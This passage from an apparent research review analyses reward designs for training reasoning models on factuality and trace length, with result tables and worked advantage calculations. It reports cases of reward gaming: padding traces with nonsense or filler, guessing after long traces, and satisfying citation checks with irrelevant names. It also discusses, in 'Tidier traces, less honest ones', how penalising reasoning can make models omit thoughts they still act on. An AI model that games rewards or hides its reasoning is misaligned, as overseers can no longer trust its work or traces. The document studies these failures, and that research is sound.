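| R1-Distill, KnowRL | 48.3 | 48.9 | 47.0 | 34.0 |

The models gave fewer wrong answers because they declined to answer more often, not because they recalled more. Skywork's share of correct answers on SimpleQA fell from 4.8% before training to 3.2% after KnowRL. The higher break-even point could explain KnowRL's extra refusals even if the fact score had no effect.

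An experiment with parts of the reward, run once per setting on R1-Distill, suggests that the fact score did little to reduce wrong answers.

| Reward | SimpleQA, wrong | GPQA | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format only | 74.0 | 39.4 | 30.0 |
| Format and facts | 80.7 | 47.5 | 40.0 |
| Format and outcome | 60.7 | 38.9 | 40.0 |
| All three | 57.7 | 36.9 | 33.3 |

Adding the fact score to the format reward alone increased wrong answers by almost seven percentage points, but adding it to the format and outcome rewards reduced them by three points, or nine questions out of 300. A model can evidently fill its reasoning with supported facts and still guess the final answer.

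The fact score's effect on reasoning is just as uncertain. It raised GPQA accuracy by eight points in one pair of runs and lowered it by two in the other. Ren and colleagues emphasise the rise and conclude that the fact score encourages reasoning grounded in knowledge. But even the untrained model's GPQA score moved from 40.9% to 45.5% when they changed the sampling temperature and averaged five answers, so a single run can't establish the effect, especially on the AIME, where ten points is only three problems.

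The results do suggest that KnowRL caused no large loss on hard problems. Accuracy on OlympiadBench also rose slightly, from 7.2% to 7.6% in R1-Distill and from 4.7% to 5.8% in Skywork. Those scores are oddly low for models that solve about a third of the AIME, so truncated or misread answers may have affected them.

Outputs became much shorter during training. Ren and colleagues attribute this to the model stopping early when it lacks a fact, while still reasoning at length on problems that need it. The stable AIME results fit that explanation, but they do not report separate trace lengths for factual questions and hard problems, and comparing those lengths would test it directly.

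### When the check is exact

In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) scored reasoning steps in chess and grade-school arithmetic with rules that can't misjudge them, which removes one source of error. They call the method verifiable process supervision.

Training began with fine-tuning on synthetic traces in a fixed format. A chess trace lists three candidate moves with details such as what each captures, how play might continue and the resulting chance of winning. Because the format is fixed, a program can find each claim by its position in the text and score it against analysis from Stockfish, a strong chess engine. During reinforcement learning, the reward combines the quality of the chosen move with a weighted average of the claim scores. The weights shift towards the kinds of claim on which the model still does worst.

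The table gives the percentage of correct answers, then the percentage of answers that agree with the model's own trace. In chess, an answer agrees if it is the move given the highest chance of winning in the trace.

| Task and model | Fine-tuning only | Then answer reward | Then answer and claim rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, Qwen3-8B | 21.2 / 96.1 | 53.4 / 72.1 | 53.6 / 97.8 |
| Chess, R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 21.5 / 97.8 | 54.1 / 31.2 | 54.5 / 98.5 |
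| GSM8K, Qwen3-0.6B | 44.6 / 82.1 | 76.0 / 62.1 | 76.3 / 88.9 |

The distilled Llama became much better at chess under the answer-only reward, but it contradicted its own analysis in nearly 70% of positions. Rewarding the claims fixed this without reducing accuracy. In arithmetic, the share of correct calculations in the trace rose to 90.5%, compared with 65.8% under the answer-only reward.

The claim rewards made the claims in the traces much more accurate, but they changed answer accuracy by no more than half a point. More accurate traces are useful to people who read them, but this result suggests that removing errors from a trace will not by itself make a model solve more problems.

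Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy (2026), in *Does the Model Use What It Cites?*, found no reliable benefit from rewarding further properties of the reasoning in small models that answer questions about video. Each reasoning step cites a stretch of the clip and a box within the picture. On CLEVRER, a set of computer-generated clips of colliding objects, they added rewards for placing boxes correctly, including steps that the answer needs, and putting steps in the right order. Accuracy was 86.7% with these rewards and 87.0% without them. The overlap between the cited boxes and the correct ones was 0.667 with the rewards and 0.660 without them. When they gave each step its own credit at full weight, training became unstable and accuracy fell to 84.2%.

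Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy ran two or three random seeds for the main comparison, and the spread shows that a single run can be misleading. With one seed, the extra rewards improved box overlap by 0.017, with a confidence interval well above zero. But two runs without the extra rewards differed by 0.015. Most of the gains reported for language models in this area come from one training run per setting. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy also trained for only 1,000 steps and say they can't rule out a small effect.

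The chess and video results may differ because training had damaged the chess traces more. Answer-only training badly damaged the chess traces. In the video models, box overlap was 0.68 after fine-tuning and still 0.66 after reinforcement learning on answers and format, so the extra rewards had little damage to reverse. If this explanation is right, a designer should measure whether ordinary training is harming the trace before adding a reward that scores it.

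### Guesses have no support when the model writes them

The main objection to all these rewards is that they could discourage search. A checker can penalise a hypothesis that the model later rejects, as with the trace that considered 1225 before settling on 1215. The model could then learn to propose fewer ideas, which would hurt its performance only on problems where its first idea is wrong.

The size of this risk depends on what else varies within the group. Under KnowRL, a right answer earns 3 points more than a wrong one, while one unsupported hypothesis in a trace of 20 facts lowers the fact score by 0.05. If the group contains both right and wrong answers, including the hypothesis therefore increases the expected reward when it raises the chance of a right answer by at least about two percentage points.

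The balance changes when all eight outputs earn the same outcome reward, because that part of the reward then cancels out. Suppose all eight are wrong, seven contain only supported facts, and one contains that single failed hypothesis among its 20 facts. Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the difference of 0.05 into an advantage of −2.65 for the output that explored. An answer-only reward would have produced no update from this group. The fact score therefore trains the model not to explore on the hardest questions, where every attempt fails. FaithRL avoids this particular problem because it gives every token of a wrong answer the same −1, so all the advantages in such a group are zero.

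None of the three language-model studies counts hypotheses or backtracking before and after training. Their mathematics results make a severe loss of reasoning depth unlikely, but a milder loss could easily have gone unnoticed because FSPO scored no mathematical traces, FaithRL's tests did not include the hardest problems, and KnowRL's AIME results come from only 30 problems.

Giving tentative sentences a neutral score, as FSPO does with "Wait", does not fully protect them, because FSPO adds the average sentence score to the reward. A sentence that scores 0 lowers the average of a trace whose other sentences score 1. Suppose all eight outputs reach the right answer. Four of them contain four supported sentences and receive a reward of 2. The other four contain the same sentences plus four neutral ones, and receive 1.5. The longer outputs therefore have an advantage of −1. FSPO reverses the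 sign for their supported sentences but not for the neutral ones, so the update suppresses the exploratory text. Averaging over only the sentences that score 1 or −1 would remove this bias.

The checker must also recognise a conjecture before it can score it as neutral. "Perhaps 1225?" is plainly a question, but a model exploring that idea may write several flat statements that follow from it and contradict the passages. FaithRL's checker has no neutral label, so it must either reward or penalise every "Wait" in a successful attempt.

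A second reply is to have the model mark its conjectures. Suppose a marked sentence scores 0, while an unmarked assertion scores 1 if the evidence supports it and −1 if the evidence contradicts it. An assertion then has a positive expected score only if its chance of being supported is above one half. This gives the model an incentive to mark its weaker ideas as guesses, much as the three-valued reward encourages it to decline questions it would probably get wrong.

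The chess traces come closest to a test of this. A claim there has the form "if Black plays this move, Black's chance of winning is 87%", which can be true even when the move is bad. The program checks the evaluation of each candidate move and does not penalise the model for candidates it rejects. With these rewards, Qwen3-8B considered nearly three different moves per position. Under the answer-only reward, the number fell from 2.20 after fine-tuning to 1.65, as the model increasingly repeated the same move. Checking claims was associated with more exploration in chess, although the fixed format called for three candidates and left no room for a longer or less orderly search.

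In free text, a model could escape checking by marking a false premise as tentative. For example, it could write "Perhaps John came to the throne in 1205; ten years later would be 1215" and base its answer on that false accession date. The third reply closes this loophole by checking everything the answer relies on, whether or not it is marked.

Nie and colleagues find the sentences that matter most to the answer by removing sentences one at a time and checking which removal most lowers the probability the model gives to its final answer. They then repeat the process for that sentence, and so on back to the passage. For the distilled model, 39% of traces had no unsupported sentence on this path, compared with 6% when the judge read the whole trace, so many of the sentences that a checker would penalise were not among those that mattered most to the answer. But the team used the method only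 for evaluation. Repeating it for every output during training would take a lot of computation, and it could still select a rejected hypothesis if the sentence that refutes it makes little sense alone.

The video study tried a reward based on a similar idea, which tested whether removing a step made the right answer less likely according to a frozen copy of the model. It was one of the three extra rewards that had no consistent effect. The same study shows that a citation can be correct without the answer depending on it. When Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy blacked out the regions their models had cited, 9.7% of right answers on the computer-generated clips became wrong, compared with 4.5% when they blacked out boxes of the same size elsewhere. On everyday video, the figures were 2.3% and 2.1%, even though the cited boxes passed an automatic check on both kinds of video. A sentence in a reasoning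 trace can also be correct without the answer depending on it, so reliance needs a separate test.

Of the three replies, scoring only what the answer relies on best addresses the objection but is the hardest to carry out. Until someone shows that this works in training, FaithRL's rule of scoring sentences only in successful attempts is an easy safeguard to apply for the questions that need the most search.

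### Tidier traces, less honest ones

Penalising what a model writes while it reasons can make the visible reasoning a less faithful record of how it reached its answer, because the model may learn to leave out a thought while still acting on it. As of September 2026, OpenAI hides the trace from automated graders. This removes the direct pressure to tidy the text, but it also means the reward cannot correct false steps behind right answers. Traces can deteriorate even without that pressure, as the chess models' traces did when only answers were rewarded. Nie and colleagues saw a similar decline in the distilled model. As it trained under plain GRPO, the passages supported more of its final answers, but more of its traces contained unsupported sentences.

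## Training experiments on the length and value of thinking

The rewards covered so far protect reasoning depth only indirectly. No program can measure depth itself, so designers who want to reward it usually use the number of tokens in the thinking trace as a substitute. Most experiments with length rewards and penalties use mathematics problems and measure only accuracy and length. One uses yes-or-no judgments about content. The only experiments that train and test models on factual questions are those with MARGO, the last method below, and even their results don't separate false answers from refusals. Any conclusion about factual claims drawn from the other studies is therefore an inference.

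### Paying for longer traces

In *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks*, Dong, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to apply Netflix's internal guidelines, using human judgments as the reference. In one task, the model decides whether a user's query breaks the rules on sensitive content. In another, it decides whether the film or series named in a response fits the query.

With a reward of 1 for the right verdict and 0 for the wrong one, GRPO shortened the traces on the first task from about 300 tokens to 170. Macro F1, which here averages performance on the "yes" and "no" cases, fell from 0.805 to 0.749. The untrained model scored 0.748 when it answered without reasoning, so training had removed nearly all the benefit of thinking. Dong and colleagues call this reasoning collapse. They attribute it to quick guesses improving faster than reasoned answers early in training,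 which made the updates favour guessing. The same training improved Mistral-7B-Instruct on all four of their tasks, so the collapse does not happen in every model.

The choice of training problems can have a similar effect. According to *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), training on easy mathematics problems with a right-or-wrong reward weakens the internal features associated with deliberation, and some very hard problems reinforce the habit of giving an answer with no working.

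Dong and colleagues tried three ways of rewarding length. Let $r$ be 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, $\ell$ the output length in tokens, and $\ell^*$ a target length.

1. The unconditional reward adds a bonus that grows with $\ell$, whatever the verdict.
2. The target reward is $r + \lambda \min(0,\ \ell - \ell^*)$, which subtracts a penalty from any output shorter than the target.
3. The conditional reward, the one they recommend, is $r + \lambda\ell$ if the verdict is right and $\ell < \ell^*$, and plain $r$ otherwise.

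Dong and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.0002 and the target to 1,000 tokens for the third. They describe the first only in words, but the table uses the same values for all three.

| Output | Unconditional | Target | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 300 tokens | 1.06 | 0.86 | 1.06 |
| Right, 980 tokens | 1.20 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| Wrong, 300 tokens | 0.06 | −0.14 | 0 |
| Wrong, 980 tokens | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0 |
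| Wrong, 8,192 tokens | 1.64 | 0 | 0 |

The last row shows the flaw in the unconditional reward, which can be higher for a very long wrong answer than for a right one of normal length. The results below give macro F1 and approximate length after training.

| Training | Sensitive queries | Fitting titles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.805 / 300 | 0.539 / 280 |
| Right or wrong only | 0.749 / 170 | 0.519 / 150 |
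| Unconditional | 0.210 / 8,192 | 0.185 / 8,192 |
| Target | 0.760 / 990 | 0.525 / 950 |
| Conditional | 0.851 / 980 | 0.572 / 960 |

With the unconditional reward, the model repeated nonsense until it reached the context limit. With the target reward, it wrote coherent filler and then guessed. With the conditional reward, its traces were almost the same length as with the target reward, but it scored 0.09 higher on the first task. This is good evidence that length and useful reasoning are different.

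The two rewards differ most when every answer in a group is wrong. The target reward then reinforces the longest wrong answer, whereas the conditional reward gives all of them 0 and causes no update. When every answer is right, both rewards reinforce the longest one, even if the extra text is padding. The condition is also easy to meet on a yes-or-no question, because a guess after 900 tokens of filler is right about half the time. Dong and colleagues report only one target length and leave to future work whether the verdicts depend on the traces. The higher score suggests that the longer traces do something useful, but it doesn't show how much of their length is necessary.

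Oddly, the formula's bonus disappears at the target length, so a correct answer of 999 tokens earns a reward of 1.20 while one of 1,000 tokens earns 1.00. The trained models stopped just short of the 1,000-token target.

If the conditional reward were used to train a model that answers factual questions, it would not penalise invented facts in the trace, like any reward based on the final answer. It would also reward the model for adding text of any kind. None of these tests counted false or unsupported claims.

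### How a length penalty reduces accuracy

Developers more often want shorter traces, because long ones are slow and expensive. The obvious method is to subtract a length penalty from every answer's reward. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* how this can go wrong under GRPO. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics with 11 different rewards and kept the other settings the same.

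With $c$ equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $L$ the maximum length, two of their rewards are

$$\text{subtracted: } c - 0.3\,\frac{\ell}{L}, \qquad \text{correct-only: } c + 0.3\,c\left(1 - \frac{\ell}{L}\right)$$

The second still favours short answers, but only among right ones. Suppose $L$ is 8,000 tokens and the model gives four answers to a problem, two right and two wrong. On a harder problem, all four are wrong. GRPO turns the rewards into these advantages:

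| Group | Answer | Subtracted penalty | Correct-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | Right, 2,000 tokens | +1.13 | +1.13 |
| Mixed | Right, 6,000 tokens | +0.83 | +0.87 |
| Mixed | Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −0.76 | −1.00 |
| Mixed | Wrong, 7,000 tokens | −1.20 | −1.00 |
| All wrong | 1,000 tokens | +1.34 | 0 |
| All wrong | 3,000 tokens | +0.45 | 0 |
| All wrong | 5,000 tokens | −0.45 | 0 |
| All wrong | 7,000 tokens | −1.34 | 0 |

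In the mixed group, the subtracted length penalty discourages the long wrong answer more than the short one, so each such update slightly pushes the model towards giving up early. In the all-wrong group, the rewards differ only because of length, so the shortest answer gets a larger advantage than either right answer in the mixed group.

Making the length penalty smaller doesn't help when every answer in a group is wrong, because GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels the change. With a weight of 0.003 instead of 0.3, the advantages would have been identical. A trivial difference in length therefore still produces a full-sized update. Lee and colleagues' formula for two answers gives an advantage of exactly 1 however close the lengths are, which contradicts their statement that the advantage can grow without limit as the lengths become more alike. With their groups of 16 answers,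 it cannot exceed about 3.9.

Such groups are most common on the problems that require the most thought. All 16 answers are wrong in about 3% of groups when the model solves a problem 20% of the time, and in about 44% when it solves the problem 5% of the time.

The table gives accuracy and average tokens after training. MATH-500 is the easier of the two tests.

| Reward | MATH-500 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
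| Untrained | 88.8% / 5,553 | 30.0% / 13,298 |
| Right or wrong only | 88.8% / 4,091 | 33.3% / 11,836 |
| Subtracted penalty | 68.0% / 561 | 0.0% / 1,810 |
| Correct-only, first run | 84.4% / 2,255 | 10.0% / 8,191 |
| Correct-only, second run | 59.6% / 591 | – |
| ACOER (adaptive correct-only) | 88.4% / 2,134 | 36.7% / 8,922 |

The subtracted penalty shortened the reasoning traces by 90% on MATH-500, but the resulting model solved none of the AIME problems. Training with only a right-or-wrong reward cut token use on MATH-500 by about a quarter without reducing accuracy.

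Correct-only rewards are safer, but they can still damage the model. One of the two runs collapsed. Lee and colleagues call the other stable, based on its MATH-500 results, but it solved three AIME problems, compared with nine for the untrained model, and its accuracy on OlympiadBench fell from 55.3% to 33.2%. Most of this damage didn't show up on MATH-500, which is an easier test.

The likely reason is that groups where every answer is right have the same defect as groups where every answer is wrong. If the four answers in the second group above had all been right, the correct-only reward would have given them the same advantages, from +1.34 for the shortest to −1.34 for the longest. On easy problems, training therefore strongly favours shorter reasoning, and nothing limits this effect to easy problems.

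Another set of runs supports the proposed mechanism less than Lee and colleagues suggest. They kept the bonus for short right answers and added a weak length term for wrong ones. Even with a weight of 0.01, a thirtieth of the bonus, accuracy fell to 65.8%. But the formula printed for these runs subtracts $0.01(1-\ell/L)$ from wrong answers, which penalises short wrong answers more than long ones, while the proof assumes the opposite. Either the formula has a sign error or something else caused these collapses. The correct-only run that failed shows that the bonus for right answers can cause a collapse by itself.

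### Easing off when accuracy falls

ACOER, the remedy that Lee and colleagues propose, keeps the correct-only rule and adds two adjustments. A right answer of length $\ell$ earns

$$1 + \alpha\,\frac{\ln\left(1 + 5(1 - \ell/B)\right)}{\ln 6}$$

where the budget $B$ is 85% of the recent average length of right answers, with a floor of 512 tokens. A wrong answer earns nothing for its length. The weight $\alpha$ starts at 0.02. It grows by 2% at a time while accuracy holds, and shrinks by 5% at a time when accuracy has dropped by two points or more over the last 100 steps.

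The moving budget prevents the bonus from growing merely because the model's answers have become shorter. The changing weight reduces the pressure for short answers when accuracy starts to fall. A reimplementation of the formula needs a lower limit, because the logarithm is undefined once an answer is 20% over budget, which is only 2% longer than the recent average.

ACOER cut tokens by 62% on MATH-500 and by a third on the AIME. Accuracy fell from 78.4% to 74.6% on the hardest fifth of MATH-500's difficulty scale but rose from 76.4% to 78.1% on a larger set of 1,324 hard problems, so the fall may be due to chance. Lee and colleagues say the small accuracy gains are not statistically significant. The experiment used one small model and few repeated runs, so it is much stronger evidence that ACOER saves tokens than that it reliably prevents collapse.

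A length penalty on both right and wrong answers may be harmless if another part of the reward favours longer traces. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning*, train a model to answer questions about sound recordings. A judging model scores each reasoning trace against a list of criteria, such as whether the reasoning draws on what is audible. Longer traces tend to meet more of the criteria, so Yu and colleagues add a reward term that falls steadily with length. They report that trace length settles instead of collapsing or growing without limit. The same balance might work for a reward based on supported claims, which longer text can also raise, but it would depend on how the two terms are weighted.

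### Rescaling the reward instead of subtracting from it

A correct-only rule needs a clear line between right and wrong. A long factual answer usually has a score somewhere in between, such as the share of its claims that a checker accepts. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, offer a rule that covers both cases. Their method, GR3, divides the reward by a factor that grows with length:

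$$\hat{R} = \frac{R}{1 + \alpha\,\ell/\bar{\ell}}$$

Here $\bar{\ell}$ is the average length in the group, so a hard question that needs long answers automatically gets a larger budget. If $R$ is 0, length has no effect, so with rewards of 0 and 1 the method is another correct-only rule.

With partial scores, the penalty is proportional to the reward. Li and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.33$ for mathematics. At that value, an answer of twice the average length loses about 20% of the reward it would get at the average length. The reward for a good answer with $R = 0.9$ drops from 0.68 to 0.54, while the reward for a poor one with $R = 0.1$ drops only from 0.075 to 0.060. The model therefore can't gain much by making bad answers shorter. When they subtracted a penalty instead, traces shrank quickly and the task reward got worse at every weight they tried.

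Li and colleagues choose $\alpha$ so that an answer with the group's top reward and average length almost never gets a negative advantage. Longer right answers can still get one. If 15 of 16 answers are right and most are close to the average length, a right answer about 27% longer than average falls below the group's mean reward. If only eight are right, an answer has to be about five times the average length to fall below the mean. The method is therefore less likely to discourage a long right answer when right answers are rarer, which is when long reasoning is most likely to be necessary. They also discard groups in which every answer has the top reward, because the model could learn only from differences in length.

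They trained a seven-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The cells give accuracy and average tokens.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% / 13,213 | 39.4% / 14,032 | 92.1% / 3,994 |
| Plain GRPO | 57.1% / 11,079 | 44.7% / 12,540 | 92.1% / 5,006 |
| GR3 | 60.1% / 7,923 | 46.9% / 8,582 | 94.0% / 1,764 |

These AIME figures are averages over 32 attempts per problem, so they are steadier than most in this field. GR3 matched or beat GRPO on all three tests while using 28% to 65% fewer tokens. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, GR3 scored 41.6 to GRPO's 42.4 and used about a third fewer tokens. These results are the strongest evidence here that a model can shorten its reasoning without making it worse.

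The same study also tested a method that penalises right answers according to how many standard deviations they lie above the group's average length. On easy problems, where all the answers are about equally long, this unit makes a few extra tokens count as a large excess. A smaller model trained this way kept its AIME 2024 accuracy at 41%, level with plain GRPO, but scored between 60.5% and 76.0% on the much easier MATH-500, where GRPO scored 87.2%. Testing only on hard problems would have missed this loss of accuracy. In one case, the model answered a simple rotation problem with a single garbled line of working.

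Li and colleagues also trained chat models with a preference scorer. For Qwen3-8B, GR3 raised the Arena-Hard score from 77.2 to 92.8 with no real change in length, while GRPO reached 90.6 with answers twice as long. But they did not check whether the chat answers were true.

None of these teams has combined GR3 with a factuality reward. Judging by its formula, GR3 would probably suit rewards between 0 and 1, such as factual precision, but fail with TruthRL's reward of −1 for a wrong answer. GR3 divides the reward by a number that grows with the answer's length, so a wrong answer of half the average length would score −0.86 and one of twice the average length −0.60, which would train the model to make its wrong answers longer.

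Shifting TruthRL's three values to 0, 0.5 and 1 would fix the sign but change when the model abstains. If a refusal is a fifth of the average length and a reasoned answer is one and a half times the average, the refusal gets a rescaled reward of 0.47 and a right answer gets 0.67. Answering then has the higher expected reward only if the chance of being right exceeds 70%, compared with 50% without rescaling. Shortening the traces this way would therefore also teach the model to refuse more questions that require long reasoning.

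### When thinking overturns a right answer

All these methods try to make thinking longer or shorter, but on factual questions the same amount of thinking can help with one question and hurt with another. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3 models' answers to each question with thinking switched on and off. Each cell gives the percentage of questions on which thinking turned a wrong answer into a right one, then the percentage on which it turned a right answer into a wrong one. The first three sets contain factual questions, and GSM8K contains grade-school mathematics problems.

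| Model | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | PopQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 12.3 / 5.4 | 8.8 / 4.7 | 4.1 / 4.1 | 16.8 / 1.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.2 / 5.8 | 9.0 / 5.5 | 5.1 / 3.1 | 8.0 / 1.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.7 / 7.5 | 9.4 / 8.1 | 7.1 / 4.6 | 6.0 / 0.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 10.5 / 6.8 | 9.0 / 7.9 | 6.2 / 4.5 | 5.0 / 1.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 10.2 / 6.3 | 9.6 / 7.6 | 7.1 / 4.4 | 5.0 / 1.1 |

Thinking had a net benefit in almost every case, consistent with the recall experiments on larger models. But the errors it introduced cancelled 44% to 100% of its gains on the factual datasets, compared with 11% to 27% on GSM8K. Length results from mathematics may therefore not apply to factual questions. Further steps can derive a mathematical answer from the problem, but thinking for longer gives a model no new evidence about a fact it is unsure of.

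In one example, a model correctly named Australia as the country that administers Christmas Island when it answered directly. With thinking on, it confused the island with British territories and answered the United Kingdom. Wang and colleagues call such cases thinking-induced hallucination.

Some of the changes are due to chance, however. Models sample their answers, so a question that a model gets right half the time in both modes would go from right to wrong in a quarter of comparisons even if thinking had no effect. The study does not compare two direct answers to each question, which would measure this background rate. Other data show that thinking does make answers worse for some questions. To choose training questions for Qwen3-4B, Wang and colleagues sampled six answers in each mode and looked for questions where at least five direct answers were right and thinking did far worse.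 A question with even odds in both modes would pass that test only 0.3% of the time.

### Comparing thinking with direct answers

MARGO, the method of Wang and colleagues, changes the group from which GRPO calculates advantages. For each question, the model gives six answers with thinking and two without. A right answer earns +1 and any other −1, plus a small bonus for correct format. If thinking answers make up a share $t$ of the group, and $\mu_T$ and $\mu_N$ are the average rewards with and without thinking, then before division by the standard deviation

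$$A_{\text{thinking}} = (R - \mu_T) + (1-t)(\mu_T - \mu_N)$$

$$A_{\text{direct}} = (R - \mu_N) - t\,(\mu_T - \mu_N)$$

The first part compares an answer with others in the same mode. The second raises the advantages of answers that used thinking when thinking does better on that question than the other mode, and lowers them when it does worse.

| Group | Right, with thinking | Wrong, with thinking |
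|---|---|---|
| Thinking answers only | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| With two right direct answers | +0.77 | −1.29 |
| With two wrong direct answers | +1.29 | −0.77 |

A correct answer reached by thinking still gets a positive advantage when direct answering does better, so the method weakens the reinforcement of thinking but doesn't remove it. The average advantage across all six thinking answers is positive only if thinking does better than direct answering.

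The table gives average accuracy on six sets of factual questions and on three mathematics tests (AMC 2023, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025).

| Model and training | Factual questions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, direct answers, untrained | 20.3% | 37.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking, untrained | 22.8% | 78.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO on thinking answers | 23.3% | – |
| Qwen3-4B, MARGO | 25.5% | 78.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, direct answers, untrained | 25.7% | 39.0% |
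| Qwen3-8B, thinking, untrained | 27.6% | 79.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO on thinking answers | 27.9% | – |
| Qwen3-8B, MARGO | 29.6% | 80.7% |

The factual gains are modest but appear on all six sets for both models. In Qwen3-4B, MARGO also reduced the share of correct direct answers that thinking overturned on the three sets examined, while ordinary GRPO barely changed it. It seems odd that Qwen3-8B's accuracy nearly doubled on SimpleQA Verified, from 4.6% to 9.0%, but rose only from 5.0% to 5.8% on SimpleQA, the benchmark from which SimpleQA Verified is derived.

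The mathematics results are better evidence of preserved depth than most factuality studies offer, because the tests include hard problems, allow up to 32,768 tokens and average accuracy over 16 attempts per problem. On AIME 2025, accuracy rose from 64.4% to 65.4% in Qwen3-4B and from 67.3% to 70.2% in Qwen3-8B. Output length on factual questions changed little, falling by 3% to 5% in Qwen3-4B and rising by at most 1.5% in Qwen3-8B, so the gains did not come from shortening the traces. Wang and colleagues do not report output lengths for mathematics.

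Whether the comparison between modes caused the gains is less certain. The second part of the formula adds the same amount to the advantage of every thinking answer to a question. In the simplest form of policy-gradient training, such a constant has no effect on average, because the prompt determines whether the model thinks, so one thinking trace can become less likely only if others become more likely. MARGO also trains the model's direct answers, which use the same weights, and changes how much each question counts through the standard deviation. Either could account for part of the improvement. A fair test would train on both kinds of answer but calculate their advantages separately, which none of the study's comparison methods does.

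The choice of training questions was essential. Wang and colleagues kept only TriviaQA questions on which the two modes differed clearly, 5,660 of 76,523 for the smaller model. When they trained that model on the same number of random questions, its average accuracy was 22.9%, about the same as without training. To find the useful questions, they sampled 12 answers to each of the 76,523 questions, or about 918,000 answers per model.

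MARGO's reward doesn't check claims in the trace. It also treats "I don't know" as a wrong answer. A two-valued reward that did the same led models in the TruthRL experiments to stop abstaining, so MARGO may have increased false answers along with accuracy. The judging model already labels refusals separately from wrong answers, but Wang and colleagues count both as incorrect.

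## Training experiments with models that search for evidence

When a reward depends on claims being supported, a model that answers from memory can only recall more evidence or make fewer claims. A search agent, which alternates between thinking and querying a search engine and reading the results, can also look for the missing evidence. In the Magna Carta example, neither snippet supported the claim about Runnymede, but an agent could run another query and cite what it found.

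When an agent searches for evidence, the reward model can compare its claims with the text it retrieved, so the reward model doesn't have to search. GRPO works much as it does without search, except that the updates skip tokens copied from web pages because the policy did not write them.

### Paying for every link in the chain

In *Chaining the Evidence*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) trained agents on puzzles that link several facts. One puzzle starts from a charity that raises money for three health organisations and ends by asking which body took over a scenic road in the early 1970s. An agent rewarded only for correct final answers identified the road and named the right body without working out the charity or the city in the puzzle, a response that still earns full marks under that reward.

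Their reward, CaRR, uses a language model to split each question into single-fact statements, with placeholders for the unknown names. For each response, a judging model then counts the statements that pass three tests:

1. The final response gives a name for every placeholder in the statement.
2. The cited pages fully support the statement. The judge sees only what the agent retrieved from those pages, and only the first 20 addresses count, so citing everything doesn't help.
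3. A chain of supported statements connects it to the final answer.

With $z$ equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $C$ the share of statements that pass and $C_{\max}$ the highest share in the group, the reward is

$$R = 0.7\,z + 0.3\,z\,\frac{C}{C_{\max}}$$

For example, the two-hop question "Who was the father of the king who granted Magna Carta?" breaks down into the statements "[the king] granted Magna Carta" and "[the answer] was the father of [the king]". Suppose three responses name King John and Henry II, a fourth names the wrong father, and each cited page supports only one fact.

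| Response | C | Answer-only reward | Citation-aware reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, both hops cited | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Right, no citation for the charter | 1/2 | 1 | 0.85 |
| Right, no citation for the father | 0 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Wrong father | – | 0 | 0 |

The penalty for leaving out the citation for the father is twice as large, because the charter statement also fails the third test when nothing connects the charter to Henry II.

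In this group, the third response still gets a small positive advantage (+0.16), because the wrong answer lowers the average. If the fourth response were also right and fully cited, the two incomplete responses would get −0.30 and −1.51, while an answer-only reward would produce no update. The pressure to cite is therefore strongest on questions that the agent already answers reliably. It also depends on the other responses in the group. If none cited both hops, the best incomplete one would earn the full 1.00.

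### More searching, and better answers

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen3 thinking models on 832 example trajectories (complete records of thoughts, tool calls and results), then trained them by reinforcement learning on 2,234 questions. The table shows average accuracy on four sets of difficult search questions at two token limits: 64,000, as in training, and 128,000.

| Training | 4B model | 30B model |
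|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 22.8% / 30.3% | 29.3% / 37.6% |
| Then answer-only reward | 27.8% / 28.7% | 35.6% / 37.0% |
| Then citation-aware reward | 32.8% / 36.6% | 38.2% / 43.0% |

Agents trained with the answer-only reward improved within the token limit used in training, but with twice that limit they did slightly worse than before reinforcement learning. Changes in tool use may explain this. Under both rewards, the number of tool calls fell at first as the agents learnt to avoid running out of tokens. It then kept rising under the citation-aware reward, but rose only slightly under the answer-only reward before falling again. The citation-aware reward therefore made these agents search more, and their accuracy also rose.

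The size of the gain is less certain. With 128,000 tokens, the smaller model beat answer-only training by 8 points at the chosen citation weight of 0.3, but by only about 2 points at a weight of 0.1 and 4 at 0.5. Zhang and colleagues compared the weights on the same four test sets used for the headline results, which may overstate the gain at the best weight.

On BrowseComp, one of the four question sets, they also examined questions that all three versions of the larger agent had answered correctly. Each question broke down into 10.1 statements on average. The fine-tuned agent satisfied 4.5 of them, the answer-only agent 4.0 and the citation-aware agent 5.2. Answer-only training left correct answers with less support than before, but even the citation-aware agent failed to document about half of the statements.

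With the 4B model, giving the citation score to wrong answers as well lowered average accuracy from 36.6% to 27.1%, below that of answer-only training. When few attempts in a group succeed, a well-cited wrong answer can get a positive advantage. CaRR therefore needs to limit the citation score to correct answers, just as FaithRL scored reasoning sentences only in successful attempts. Dropping the third test instead lowered accuracy to 31.9%, because agents learnt to satisfy statements with names that had nothing to do with the answer.

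### Criteria that change during training

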